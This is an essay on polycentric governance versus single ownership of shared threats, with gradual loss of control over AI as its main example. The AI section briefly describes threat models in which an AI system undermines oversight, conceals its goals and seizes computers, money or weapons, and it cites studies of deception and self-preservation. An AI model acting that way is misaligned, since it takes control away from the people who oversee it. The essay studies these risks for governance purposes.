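# Polycentric governance and the assumption that every threat needs a single owner

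## The commons, threats without an owner, and gradual loss of control over AI

In polycentric governance, many formally independent centres of decision take account of one another under some shared rules. A centre of decision is any public or private body that makes and carries out its own decisions on part of a problem, such as a town council, a water company, a ministry or a professional association. The American political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom studied such arrangements from the 1960s onwards and argued that they can manage shared problems, often better than a central authority can. Many writers on crises and emerging risks instead assume that nobody will deal with a threat that nobody owns. They propose a single owner, a body with the mandate, information, authority and accountability for the whole threat.

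People debated these positions in land, water and city government long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). The classic argument for putting somebody in charge uses the example of a shared pasture.

### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) describes a pasture open to all, where each herder decides alone whether to add another animal. The herder keeps all the proceeds from the extra animal, which Hardin puts at nearly +1. The animal also wears down the grass, but all the herders share that loss, so the one who added the animal bears only a fraction of −1. Hardin took the example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd and used it to argue for limits on population growth.

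Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage to the grazing. (Hardin sets the damage at 1, but then the group only breaks even. For ruin, the damage has to exceed the gain, as it will once the land carries more cattle than it can feed.) The ten share the loss equally, so a herder who adds an animal gains 1, loses 0.2, and comes out 0.8 ahead. The other nine reason the same way, and once all ten have added an animal, each has gained 1 and lost ten times 0.2, or 2. Everyone is then worse off by 1, but a herder who holds back alone gives up 1 to save 0.2.

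The trap occurs whenever the damage from one animal is larger than its owner's gain but smaller than that gain multiplied by the number of herders. With ten herders, that means damage between 1 and 10 times the gain, and with a thousand herders, between 1 and 1,000 times. The more people share the land, the more harm each herder can do and still profit.

Hardin saw two solutions. The first is private property, which puts the whole loss on the person who causes it. A herder who owns the fenced pasture would bear the full loss of 2 from an animal that earns 1, and so would not add the animal. Where fencing is impossible, as with air and water, Hardin called for coercive laws or taxes. A tax of 0.9 on each extra animal would turn the herder's gain of 0.8 into a loss of 0.1. He did not expect appeals to conscience to work, because people who respond to them lose out to those who don't.

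Hardin's second remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected, and he admitted that the officials who administer it are prone to corruption and need watching. He later narrowed his claim. In his Econlib encyclopaedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he attributes ruin to the "unmanaged commons", which leaves open who should manage it. Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, recalls that scholars in the mid-twentieth century mostly saw two options, the market for private goods and "the" government for everything else, and that they recommended a single governmental unit for cities. In her own fieldwork, she found many users who managed shared resources themselves.

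### What kind of good safety is

Ostrom objected to the choice between market and state partly because it rested on too short a list of goods. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson had divided goods into private and public ones. The Ostroms classified goods by how hard it is to keep people from benefiting and how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Both vary by degree, and together they give four types of goods.

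| | One person's use leaves much less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: a groundwater basin | Public good: a weather forecast |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: food | Toll good: a theatre |

Hardin's pasture is a common-pool resource, but safety from a shared threat is mostly a public good, like a weather forecast. A health service that stops an epidemic at the port protects residents whether or not they paid tax, and protecting one resident leaves no less protection for the others. Ostrom's examples of public goods include national defence, fire protection, and the peace and security of a community.

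The herders' arithmetic also applies to safety, but with the gains and losses reversed. Suppose a body spends 1 unit on a safety measure that brings a benefit of 0.2 units to each of ten bodies, including itself. The ten together gain 1 unit, but the body that acts loses 0.8, so it has good reason to wait for somebody else. Public goods such as safety are therefore undersupplied, while pastures are overused, and the two problems need different remedies. Rules for a pasture tell people to hold back, and neighbours can check by counting cows. Rules for safety have to get somebody to look for trouble, fund the search and act on the result, and it is much harder for neighbours to spot a failure to look. Private property isn't a remedy here either, because nobody can divide epidemic control into private shares.

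Threats without an owner only partly resemble a commons. Hardin treated pollution as a commons in reverse, where people put something in instead of taking something out, and Ostrom lists the global atmosphere among the common-pool resources. A company that releases a dangerous product resembles Hardin's factory owner on the riverbank, who saves the cost of cleaning up and lets the neighbours live with the waste. Lessons from pastures and fisheries may therefore apply directly to restraining those who add to a danger. But finding, judging and preparing for the danger are public goods, and fishermen's success in sharing out a catch is weaker evidence about those.

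### Threats that fall between mandates

Unlike a house fire, a slow threat gets no immediate attention and has no equivalent of a fire brigade with a duty to respond. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call such threats creeping crises in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. They define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and from place to place. Their definition also says that smaller events foreshadow the crisis, political and public attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities deal with it partially or too little.

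Antibiotic resistance is one of Boin and colleagues' examples. Doctors in rich countries prescribe the drugs improperly, struggling health systems elsewhere use them as a cure-all, and bacteria adapt over many years. People see an infection that doesn't respond to treatment in one hospital, and later in another. Boin and colleagues point out that dealing well with a symptom can make matters worse, because attention fades while the cause persists. AIDS followed a similar course in the United States. People died of it for years before the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis, after the film star Rock Hudson died in 1985.

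Creeping crises lack an owner partly because of how governments divide their work. Risk regulators monitor dangers that everyone already accepts as dangers, and emergency managers take over when something has gone wrong. A creeping crisis is not yet an accepted risk or an emergency, so neither group deals with it. Few politicians are quick to take it up, because whoever acknowledges it takes on some of the blame for earlier neglect, and a minister may well calculate that it will erupt after the next election. The public may not press for action either, since it often depends on whatever produces the threat, such as cheap antibiotics or phones that collect personal data.

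Boin and colleagues conclude that an organised early response is unlikely without defined ownership. This is a cautious version of the single-owner premise, and they expect it to hold but have not measured it. Their article proposes a definition and a research programme, and its open questions include what determines ownership and which creeping crises authorities have managed successfully. Its opening cases (COVID-19, AIDS, the European migration crisis of 2015 and Dutch organised crime) all erupted. A slow threat that several unconnected bodies dealt with in time would leave little trace, so such a collection could easily miss it. The researchers also warn against acting too early, because a government can lose the public's trust by taking drastic measures against an uncertain danger, and many problems go away by themselves.

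### Gradual loss of control over AI

Researchers have not settled on a definition of loss of control over AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveys the published definitions and finds them too diverse to yield a common one. A widely used definition comes from the 2025 expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026): AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This describes the outcome but does not specify how it comes about.

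Loss of control can be active, when an AI system works to undermine human oversight, or passive, when people stop exercising that oversight. It can also happen suddenly or over years. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) separates these two distinctions, which are easily confused. For example, an AI system could undermine its overseers slowly, while a government could give away an important power quickly.

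In a sudden takeover, a highly capable system conceals its goals and then seizes computers, money or weapons before anyone can respond. Such an event has an identifiable time and cause, and the developer and the security services would at least know that it was their responsibility. In a gradual loss of control, people lose the ability to direct or correct AI systems and what depends on them step by step, without one decisive event. This can happen without any system having hostile aims. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, summarise the passive route: competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, the decisions grow too complex or opaque to follow, and effective oversight becomes impractical or impossible. Some authors expect a decisive event at the end. *Dimensional Characterization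 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes lesser disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, but people could also lose control gradually without any such event.

Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI system set prices and place orders because a rival that does so throws away less food. At first a manager approves every order, but after a year without a serious mistake the chain stops requiring approval. A benefits agency with a nine-month backlog lets a system decide the simple claims, then the harder ones, and does not replace caseworkers who retire. An army lets a system choose which incoming missiles to shoot down because its crews have only seconds to decide, and later takes the system's advice on where to move troops. Each organization has good reasons for relying on AI, and in the first year each could easily return to human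 decisions.

Fifteen years on, the chain's suppliers have AI systems that deal only with other AI systems. Nobody at the agency can work a claim by hand, and the army won't risk switching its system off unless its opponents do the same. A competition authority has watched the prices, an ombudsman has looked into wrongly refused claims, and a defence ministry has kept the rules of engagement up to date. None of them was responsible for checking whether people could still take the decisions back. Like the herders, each organisation using these systems keeps all the time or money it saves and bears only a small part of the shared loss. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could drive this process until people can no longer reverse it.

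Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this prospect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than instantaneously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists slow growth in AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence as one possible route, but holds that current systems are not yet capable enough for a loss of control. The experimental evidence mostly concerns AI systems that work against their overseers. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025, and called loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. They did not assess the passive route, so for now the case for it rests more on reasoning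 about incentives than on measurement.

That reasoning has a weakness. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that speeds the slide but none that slows it, although people have often resisted, redirected or reinterpreted new technologies. The objection is fair, and it bears on who needs to be in charge, because caseworkers' unions, courts, voters and rival firms are all centres of decision that can push back without instructions from an owner of the whole problem. But they need a visible change to oppose, and a supermarket's decision to stop asking for a manager's signature is easy to miss.

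Can many decision-making centres, each responsible for part of the problem, notice a gradual loss of control over AI and act on it together while people can still reverse it? Or does such a threat need a single owner, and would one body do any better?

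## The case for a single owner

Boin and colleagues expect little early action on a slow threat without defined ownership. That is only one reason for putting a single body in charge. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People neglect a threat that nobody answers for.
2. Only a body that sees the whole threat can recognise it.
3. Only one authority can settle conflicts between the bodies involved and set priorities.
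4. Several bodies that share a task will leave the work to one another or do the same work twice.

The conclusion is that the threat needs one owner. The premises concern different things (responsibility, knowledge, power and effort), so a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest argument for a single owner is about authority. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in fear of attack, because each has to judge alone what safety requires and has reason to distrust the rest. They escape this fear by handing that judgement to a sovereign, which can be one person or an assembly. Hobbes thought that dividing the sovereign's powers destroyed them, and he blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared those powers.

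But Hobbes's sovereign answers to no subject. John Locke objected to this kind of absolute rule in 1689, arguing that people who fear polecats and foxes gain nothing by putting themselves at the mercy of a lion. Hobbes also admitted that sovereigns have no sovereign above them. He accepted this because kings who face each other armed still keep their own subjects in work. So even Hobbes did not think that every danger requires a single power over everyone concerned.

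American reformers made a similar case about local government. Large metropolitan areas had dozens or hundreds of municipalities, school boards and water districts. Reformers called this chaotic and complained that small units could not plan for a whole region, that neighbouring units duplicated each other's services, and that voters could not tell whom to blame. In 1966 the Committee for Economic Development, a group of business leaders, proposed cutting the country's roughly 80,000 local governments by at least 80 per cent. The Ostroms' work on polycentric governance began as a dispute with these reformers.

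In his 1973 essay *Leviathan or Oblivion?*, the American political scientist William Ophuls combined Hobbes's argument with Hardin's example of a shared pasture. He held that people cannot solve environmental problems by cooperating, and that only a government with strong powers of coercion can. But the ruin of a pasture where herders act alone doesn't show that only such a government can save it, because the herders could also meet and agree on rules.

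For practical reasons, corporate risk managers keep a register of dangers and write one owner's name beside each. The International Organization for Standardization's 2009 vocabulary of risk management defines a risk owner as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. This works well for a warehouse fire, because the warehouse manager can buy sprinklers and may be dismissed for failing to. When a threat crosses several organisations, naming an owner makes that person accountable but gives them no power over the other organisations.

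### How much each premise supports

The claim about neglect is the most convincing of the four, though it supports less than it seems to. Officials have more work than they can finish, and they start with the work they will have to explain if it goes wrong, so a task that nobody will ask about can wait for years.

Many cities require householders to clear the snow from the pavement in front of their own house. People can then walk down the street even though nobody is in charge of all of it. An empty house has no householder to clear the snow, so somebody, such as the council, needs the duty to clear whatever no householder is responsible for. This is residual responsibility, the duty to deal with whatever falls within no other body's mandate. The council can have this duty without taking over the clearing that householders already do.

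Neglect is therefore a reason to make sure that somebody answers for every part of a threat, but not to put one body in charge of all the parts. With the supermarket chain, the benefits agency and the army, nobody had the duty to check whether people could still take decisions back from AI systems. A body could have that duty without setting prices, deciding claims or commanding troops. The job would still be hard, because a body responsible for unclaimed threats first has to find them, whereas anyone can see an uncleared pavement. It would also need money and staff for work that it can't describe in advance.

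The claim that only a body with a view of the whole can recognise a threat is also partly right. A doctor who sees one unusual case of pneumonia treats it and moves on. If twenty hospitals each see one in the same week, a person with all twenty reports may recognise an outbreak that none of the doctors could. This is a good argument for collecting the reports in one place, but whoever reads them need not also direct the response. Weather services collect observations from thousands of stations and issue warnings, and farmers, airlines and ports decide for themselves what to do.

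A central body also has blind spots. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no central office can collect it all. Even a body that receives all the reports can misread them, and then nobody else has the reports needed to correct it.

More information won't settle some disagreements, so somebody has to choose. In the *Module 1 report* of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, the inquiry's chair, former judge Heather Hallett (2024), imagines a health department that wants health facilities at the border to prepare for a pandemic. The Home Office would have to build them, and the foreign and trade departments might reasonably disagree about whether they were worth having. If the health department also wanted financial support for people and businesses, the Treasury might reasonably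 worry about the cost.

But settling disputes is a smaller job than running everything. A court decides between two companies without managing either, and a prime minister can overrule two departments on one question and leave them in charge of the rest. An authority's mistakes also spread further when it decides more for everybody.

The last premise combines two complaints. The first is free-riding, where each body waits for another to pay. The safety measure costs 1 and brings 0.2 to each of ten bodies, so one body acting for all ten would count the whole benefit of 2 and go ahead. But the ten could also pay 0.1 each, and each would come out 0.1 ahead. They would need a way to make everyone pay, such as a compulsory levy, and whoever collects the levy would not have to run the work.

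The opposite complaint is duplication, where too many bodies do the same work. Duplication wastes money in routine work, but the political scientist Martin Landau pointed out in 1969 that it also protects against failure. If two inspectors each independently miss one fault in ten, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. The second inspector helps much less if both tend to miss the same faults.

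### The four parts of ownership

An owner in the full sense has a mandate, information, authority and accountability. A mandate is the duty to deal with the threat. Information means seeing the signs of the threat and knowing what others are doing about it. Authority is the power to make others act, through orders, rules or money. Accountability means that somebody outside can demand an explanation and penalize failure.

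Neglect of a threat is a reason to give somebody a mandate and make them answerable. Scattered warning signs are a reason to collect information, and conflicts between departments are a reason to give somebody authority. The case for giving one body the mandate, accountability, information and authority also depends on showing that they work badly when divided among different bodies.

Governments sometimes separate the job of investigating accidents from the job of deciding what changes to require on purpose. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to order them. In 1974 Congress made the board independent of the transport department so that investigators could criticise the department freely.

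Defenders of single ownership reasonably reply that a body with authority but little information gives bad orders, one with information but no authority issues warnings that others can ignore, and one that answers for results it can't control becomes a scapegoat. Separation works in aviation partly because the National Transportation Safety Board knows where to send its findings, and the law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each recommendation. Without such links, separate bodies could fail as a group even if each did its own part well.

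### A pandemic with a lead department

The United Kingdom had named an owner for pandemics long before Covid-19. Its lead government department model assigns each kind of emergency to the department that deals with the subject every day. The transport department leads on rail accidents, the environment department on floods, and the Department of Health and Social Care on pandemics.

The government had also recognised the danger. From 2005 its risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. In 2018 officials told a new health secretary that the chance of an influenza pandemic was about 3 per cent a year, with 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case.

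Hallett concluded that the UK was nevertheless ill prepared. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and ministers and officials virtually abandoned it when the coronavirus arrived. Emma Reed, who was responsible for emergency preparedness at the health department, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. Contact tracing was neglected even though it had an owner. It was one of the functions of Public Health England, an agency of the department, but nobody had built a system that could expand to the size of a pandemic.

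The department also worked within what Hallett called a labyrinth. Two official groups preparing for influenza overlapped. Directors of public health, who run public health services for local authorities, did not routinely sit on the local emergency planning forums because nobody invited them. A secretariat in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, coordinated emergency planning but was not in charge of other departments' work. The committee of ministers that oversaw preparations for both natural hazards and deliberate threats last met in February 2017, and the government abolished it in July 2019.

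Hallett thought the lead-department model was unsuited to an emergency as large as a pandemic. She accepted that a specialist department could lead on a rail accident or a flood, but a pandemic involves the whole of government, and she doubted that any one department could coordinate that on top of its daily work. The health department could not settle disputes with the Home Office or the Treasury, and it was not the right body to coordinate with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which run their own health services. Oliver Letwin, who had overseen resilience as a minister, told the Inquiry that a single department cannot "own" such a risk, and Hallett agreed.

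Once the pandemic took hold, the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office led the response, rather than the department in charge of preparing for a pandemic. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, said the government had asked too much of the health department early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

Hallett recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies on this scale and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. It would monitor other departments, help them correct problems and take unresolved ones to a single committee of ministers, chaired by the prime minister or deputy prime minister. She also wanted far fewer committees and working groups below that level.

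### What the government kept

The UK Government accepted part of this in its *Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1 Report* (2025). It had already set up a single ministerial committee for resilience, with the health secretary as a standing member. But it kept lead departments even for catastrophic risks and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside them. It argued that the department that deals with a subject every day has the best understanding, relationships and means to act, and that no organisation can manage such risks alone.

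In a statement to the House of Lords a week later, the government defended the model for "lower-scale emergencies", a narrower defence than in its written response (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett complained of opaque language that concealed a lack of concrete action, citing the recommendation on lead departments as one of two examples.

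That July, the UK Government (2025) reported in its *Module 1 Implementation Update* that the Cabinet Office now "co-leads each whole-system risk". The Cabinet Office had written an operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for when it would take over the response. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore power, other departments would look after their own sectors, such as hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. The government feared that moving the departments' planning duties to the centre would duplicate work and confuse the people who had to deal with them.

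A lead department still owned each risk in the national assessment in mid-2026, when the UK Government (2026) published its *Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report*. For crisis response, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for one group to set strategy and another to carry it out. In its reply to the Inquiry's second report, the UK Government (2026) pointed to a default arrangement of two Cabinet committees that divide the work the same way.

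Hallett wants fewer bodies so that everyone can see who is responsible. The government keeps lead departments because it believes they provide a clear line of accountability. Sharing the lead may weaken accountability, since after a failure each of the two leaders can blame the other. The government ran its largest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025 but does not plan to publish the report until winter 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether the new arrangement works better.

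### Whether the health department was the wrong owner

The health department had only some of the parts of ownership, so the case does not prove that single ownership fails.

| Part of ownership | What the health department had before Covid-19 |
|---|---|
| Mandate | The duty to lead on preparing for a pandemic, responding to it and recovering from it |
| Information | Detailed plans for influenza, with poor links to work on other dangerous diseases |
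| Authority | Power over its own agencies, but not over the Home Office, the Treasury or the devolved governments |
| Answerability | Its ministers answered to Parliament, but after February 2017 no committee of ministers met to check preparations across government |

A defender of single ownership can fairly say that the UK never tried it, because the government gave the department a duty without the power to carry it out. Hallett's main remedy is to move that duty to the Cabinet Office, which, with the prime minister's backing, could have settled a dispute about the border or financial support.

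A more powerful Cabinet Office, which Hallett wanted in charge, might have ordered better preparations for influenza and still been unready for a coronavirus. The Cabinet Office had worked with other departments to produce the risk assessments that put influenza first. Scottish officials took the UK assessment and replaced its population figures with Scottish ones, while the Welsh Government relied on the UK version, so the four governments shared one view of the danger.

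Several of Hallett's other recommendations address this problem. She asked for risk assessments that reflect each nation's circumstances, teams from outside government to challenge official plans, and an independent statutory body to assess how well prepared the country is. Each of the four governments would also have its own ministerial committee. She proposed a strong centre inside each government and outsiders who can tell it that it is wrong, which is quite different from a single owner.

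The UK's experience counts most clearly against naming an owner and then assuming that somebody is dealing with the threat. It gives some support to having an authority that can settle disputes between departments, but little to giving one body all four parts of ownership. The evidence covers one country and one emergency, and comes from an inquiry held after the failure. Covid-19 also became obvious within weeks, unlike a creeping crisis.

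Hallett's remedy requires an authority over everyone involved, which many shared threats lack. The Cabinet Office can direct other departments because it has the prime minister's backing. Competing companies and rival states have no such authority in common, so they would have to create one before anyone could make it responsible for a threat.

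## What polycentric governance means

People with no authority above them can still monitor one another, make agreements and take disputes to an arbitrator. Theorists of polycentric governance try to explain when that is enough. They have changed the definition several times since 1951, and some now include good results in it. That definition makes it impossible to test whether many centres deal well with a threat, because centres that dealt with it badly would not count as polycentric.

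### From laboratories to city governments

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). He wanted to explain why science makes progress although nobody directs it. According to Aligica and Tarko's *Polycentricity* (2012), he thought that researchers' efforts add up because they choose their own problems but share the aim of finding the truth. In a 1962 lecture, Polanyi compared them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle, each watching the others and looking for a piece that now fits. If they had to wait for instructions, the group could work only as fast as its leader could think. Polanyi saw the same kind of order in markets, where buyers and sellers respond to one another, and in the law, where judges decide independently but follow common procedures.

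Ten years later, two political scientists and an economist applied the idea to American cities. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) attacked the reformers' view that these areas had "too many governments and not enough government". They borrowed the nickname "Gargantua" for the single metropolitan government that reformers wanted. They argued that different services suit different sizes of organisation, not that small governments are better than large ones.

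Ostrom and colleagues (1961) called a metropolitan area polycentric if it had many centres of decision that were formally independent of each other. Michael McGinnis, a political scientist who worked with the Ostroms at Indiana University, stresses in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (2016) that they left it as "an empirical question in particular cases" whether the centres form a system. The centres do so to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, sign contracts and cooperate, or turn to a central body to resolve conflicts. The theory therefore allowed for a centre from the start. In a footnote, Ostrom and colleagues also conceded that competition and collaboration between governments can do harm, and that some form of central decision-making may then have to consider the interests of the whole area.

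Critics read the argument as a simple market model, or as a defence of American cities as they were. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) replied that he expected markets alone to fail to provide public goods. He also admitted that he and his co-authors had "seriously neglected" the general rules that Polanyi thought essential. His new definition describes many centres that act independently but adjust to one another within a general system of rules. A market needs property law and enforceable contracts, and towns have little reason to sign agreements that their neighbours can break without penalty.

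Somebody has to enforce those rules, and Hobbes argued that this requires a sovereign. Vincent Ostrom answered with the American constitution, which gives several bodies the power to block one another. A court can strike down a law, for example, and no single office has a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. He called a system monocentric if one office does have that monopoly, and he noted that a mainly monocentric system can contain polycentric elements, and vice versa. His answer shows that a government can enforce rules against itself, but it shows less about whether the rules are good. Southern states used their independence to enforce racial segregation into the 1960s.

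Elinor Ostrom applied the idea to common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation canals, and paid more attention to how centres of different sizes fit together. In a passage that Blomquist and Schröder quote in *Seeing Polycentrically*, she describes a region where some units are governments with general duties and others are specialised, such as a water district or a private association. The specialised units can operate within larger governments that provide courts. In this nested governance, small units handle local matters and larger ones handle matters that cross the small units' borders. She also argued that centres of power at several scales give citizens more chances to correct mistakes than a single centre does.

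### Three tests

Without the claims about results, the definition comes down to three tests:

1. **Independent centres.** Can each centre make and carry out its own decisions on part of the problem?
2. **Mutual adjustment.** Do the centres change what they do in response to one another, without orders from above?
3. **Shared overarching rules.** Do some rules apply to all the centres, and does somebody enforce them?

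Ten ministries that take orders from a dictator fail the test of independence. Ten towns that ignore one another fail the test of mutual adjustment, and ten armed gangs may watch each other closely but have no shared rules. Most real arrangements pass each test to some degree, so two careful observers could disagree about a particular case.

None of the tests depends on how well the arrangement works, but some definitions do. McGinnis includes social order and efficient production at every scale in his account of the ideal, and he quotes other researchers who require effective coordination. But he would leave the amount of coordination out of the basic definition and determine it by observation. That is the better choice here, because a definition that requires coordination assumes part of the theory that needs proof.

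Aligica and Tarko give a fuller list of features. They require centres to put different ideas into practice and to make day-to-day decisions without interference from higher levels. The people subject to the rules must also find the rules useful. Seven other features can vary, such as whether centres can leave, whether information is public, and whether the centres write the rules themselves. Five of these have two options and two have three, which gives 2⁵ × 3², or 288, possible types. Many of these types may have no real example, but the list shows how a scientific community and a group of city governments can both be polycentric and have little else in common.

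### How many centres could manage a problem

The theory's supporters expect several mechanisms, including local knowledge, to replace a single owner. A town engineer, for example, knows which streets flood. McGinnis (2011) argues in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance* that people with such knowledge choose institutions better suited to local conditions, and he expects residents to regard those institutions as more legitimate. Vincent Ostrom also argued that a central office has too much to decide and gets unreliable reports because subordinates tell their superiors what they want to hear. But local knowledge is of little use when people in each place see only a harmless-looking part of the problem, as at the hospital with one odd case of pneumonia.

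Having many centres also lets people compare them. If one town collects rubbish for half of what its neighbours pay, they can ask how it does so. A single department for the whole area offers no such comparison. Comparison depends on results that people can see, and while they notice uncollected rubbish within a week, poor preparation for a pandemic may not show for decades.

People's ability to leave puts pressure on a governing centre that performs worse than others. Tiebout argued that residents can choose among towns with different services and taxes, so a badly run town risks losing taxpayers. McGinnis notes that in a polycentric system, residents may also be able to switch providers without moving house. But moving is expensive, and it solves little when the danger crosses borders. A family that moves to a town with better epidemic control can still catch the disease from visitors.

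Small centres can get the benefits of size by contracting with larger producers. The Ostroms distinguished provision, which is deciding which services to have and how to pay for them, from production, which is supplying them. Suppose a forensic laboratory costs $1 million a year and can serve twenty towns. A town with its own laboratory pays the full $1 million, while twenty towns that share one pay $50,000 each. The towns can save that money without merging by buying laboratory work from the county and keeping their own patrols. Lakewood, California, went further when it became a city in 1954, hiring Los Angeles County to supply most of its services, including the police.

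Overlapping powers act as a check. If a state regulator ignores a polluting factory, a federal one may still act, and a court can stop either from abusing its powers. But bodies that can block a bad decision can usually block a good one too.

Courts and other bodies for resolving disputes deal with the conflicts that remain. If an upstream town pours sewage into a river, the town below can sue. Without a court, it can only plead, pay the polluter to stop or retaliate. This mechanism comes closest to what advocates of a single owner want, because somebody makes a decision that binds both sides. But a court can act only when someone brings a case, so it can do nothing about a harm that builds up so slowly, or spreads so widely, that nobody sues.

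Vincent Ostrom wrote that a polycentric system is efficient only if its units match the scale of the effects they deal with, develop ways of acting jointly, and can turn to some body to resolve their conflicts. Rubbish collection meets these conditions easily, but they are much harder to meet when the effects reach people far beyond the jurisdiction of any existing government.

### Arrangements that look similar

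Decentralisation means that a centre hands some of its power to smaller units and can take it back. In 1986 the British Parliament abolished the Greater London Council, which had governed the capital since 1965 and had quarrelled with Margaret Thatcher's government. The council had made many of its own decisions, but it existed only as long as Parliament allowed. An American state is more secure because Congress cannot abolish it by passing a law.

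Federalism is therefore closer to polycentric governance, and Vincent Ostrom treated the American version as an example. But McGinnis would not call a federation fully polycentric if all its units fit entirely inside larger ones, up to a single national source of authority. In such a federation, each unit deals mainly with the one above it. He looks for overlaps, such as a school district that crosses city boundaries, because they give the centres reasons to deal with each other.

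Multi-level governance means decisions that involve several levels, such as a city, a national government and the European Union. Some of these arrangements are polycentric, but others, such as a ministry with regional and local branches, work by command. Polycentric governance does not require several levels. In UC Davis' *Polycentric Governance* (2017), the political scientist Mark Lubell points out that the 1961 paper was mainly about competition and cooperation between local governments at the same level.

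People also confuse polycentric governance with self-governance by one community. Villagers who make and enforce their own rules for a forest govern themselves, but they are a single decision-making centre. The arrangement becomes polycentric when they have to deal with other villages, a forestry department and a court. According to McGinnis, Elinor Ostrom concluded that community self-governance was likely to last only within a wider polycentric system.

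Fragmentation is the hardest arrangement to distinguish from polycentric governance because the two look the same on an organisation chart. A chart shows which bodies exist, but not which of them take account of the others. For example, no chart would have revealed that England's local emergency planning forums did not routinely invite the directors of public health before Covid-19. An observer would have to read minutes and talk to officials to find this out.

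### Hard cases

The UK's lead government departments fail the test of independence, since a prime minister can overrule any of them. Scotland's government is harder to classify. Westminster created it and could legally take back its powers, but doing so against the wishes of Scottish voters would be politically very dangerous. The founders' phrase "formally independent" therefore doesn't account for bodies that are independent in practice but not in law. The reverse is also possible, for instance when a town depends on one employer for most of its taxes.

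Two rival states that build missiles in response to each other are independent, and their arms race is a form of mutual adjustment that leaves both worse off. Whether they share rules depends on their treaties and on how far they respect international law, which Aligica and Tarko think seems to fit the definition of polycentricity. It therefore matters a great deal what the centres are responding to, and none of the three tests covers this.

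A competitive market passes all three tests. Firms decide for themselves, respond to each other's prices and obey the same commercial law. McGinnis calls such a market a "degenerate" case, in the mathematical sense of extreme and simplified, because its members interact only through voluntary exchange. Vincent Ostrom insisted that markets alone provide too few public goods, so an arrangement can be polycentric and still leave a shared danger unattended.

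Health care in the United States is the most awkward case for the theory's supporters. It has private insurers, employers who pay for insurance, public and private hospitals, fifty state governments and large federal programmes. These organizations and governments are independent but respond to each other. When insurers merge to bargain for lower prices, for example, hospitals have a reason to merge too. All of them also share rules, including contract law and federal regulations on insurance. Yet the country spends more than a sixth of its national income on health care, a larger share than any other rich country, and has a lower life expectancy than most of them.

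McGinnis attributes the result to how the system grew. Companies, charities and governments each built programmes for particular groups of patients, often in response to a subsidy or a tax break. He sees no reason why these programmes should together give good value, and he expects duplication in some areas and gaps in others. Success can also hinder reform. Many early supporters of Medicare, the federal programme for older people, hoped that it would eventually cover everyone, but it soon cost far more than expected, which created strong opposition to expansion. People who already had good insurance were also reluctant to risk it for a simpler system.

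McGinnis also reads the same history more hopefully in *Commons, Institutional Diversity, and Polycentric Governance in US Health Policy*, citing the creativity of the doctors, insurers, employers, officials and patients who built the system's parts. The two readings are compatible, since a system can be good at inventing treatments but bad at getting them to everyone.

The American case does not show that health care needs a single owner. Germany has roughly ninety public health insurers, and towns, charities and companies run hospitals there. But German law requires nearly everyone to have insurance and sets common terms for the public insurers. Germany also spends a much smaller share of its income on health than the United States does. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that the content of shared rules may matter more than the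 number of centres.

### Whether the theory can fail

McGinnis calls systems such as American health care "proto-polycentric". They have many overlapping centres that adjust to one another, but they may not achieve the results that Vincent Ostrom hoped for. A sceptic may object that this protects the theory from counterevidence, because its supporters call an arrangement polycentric if it does well and fragmented or not yet fully polycentric if it does badly.

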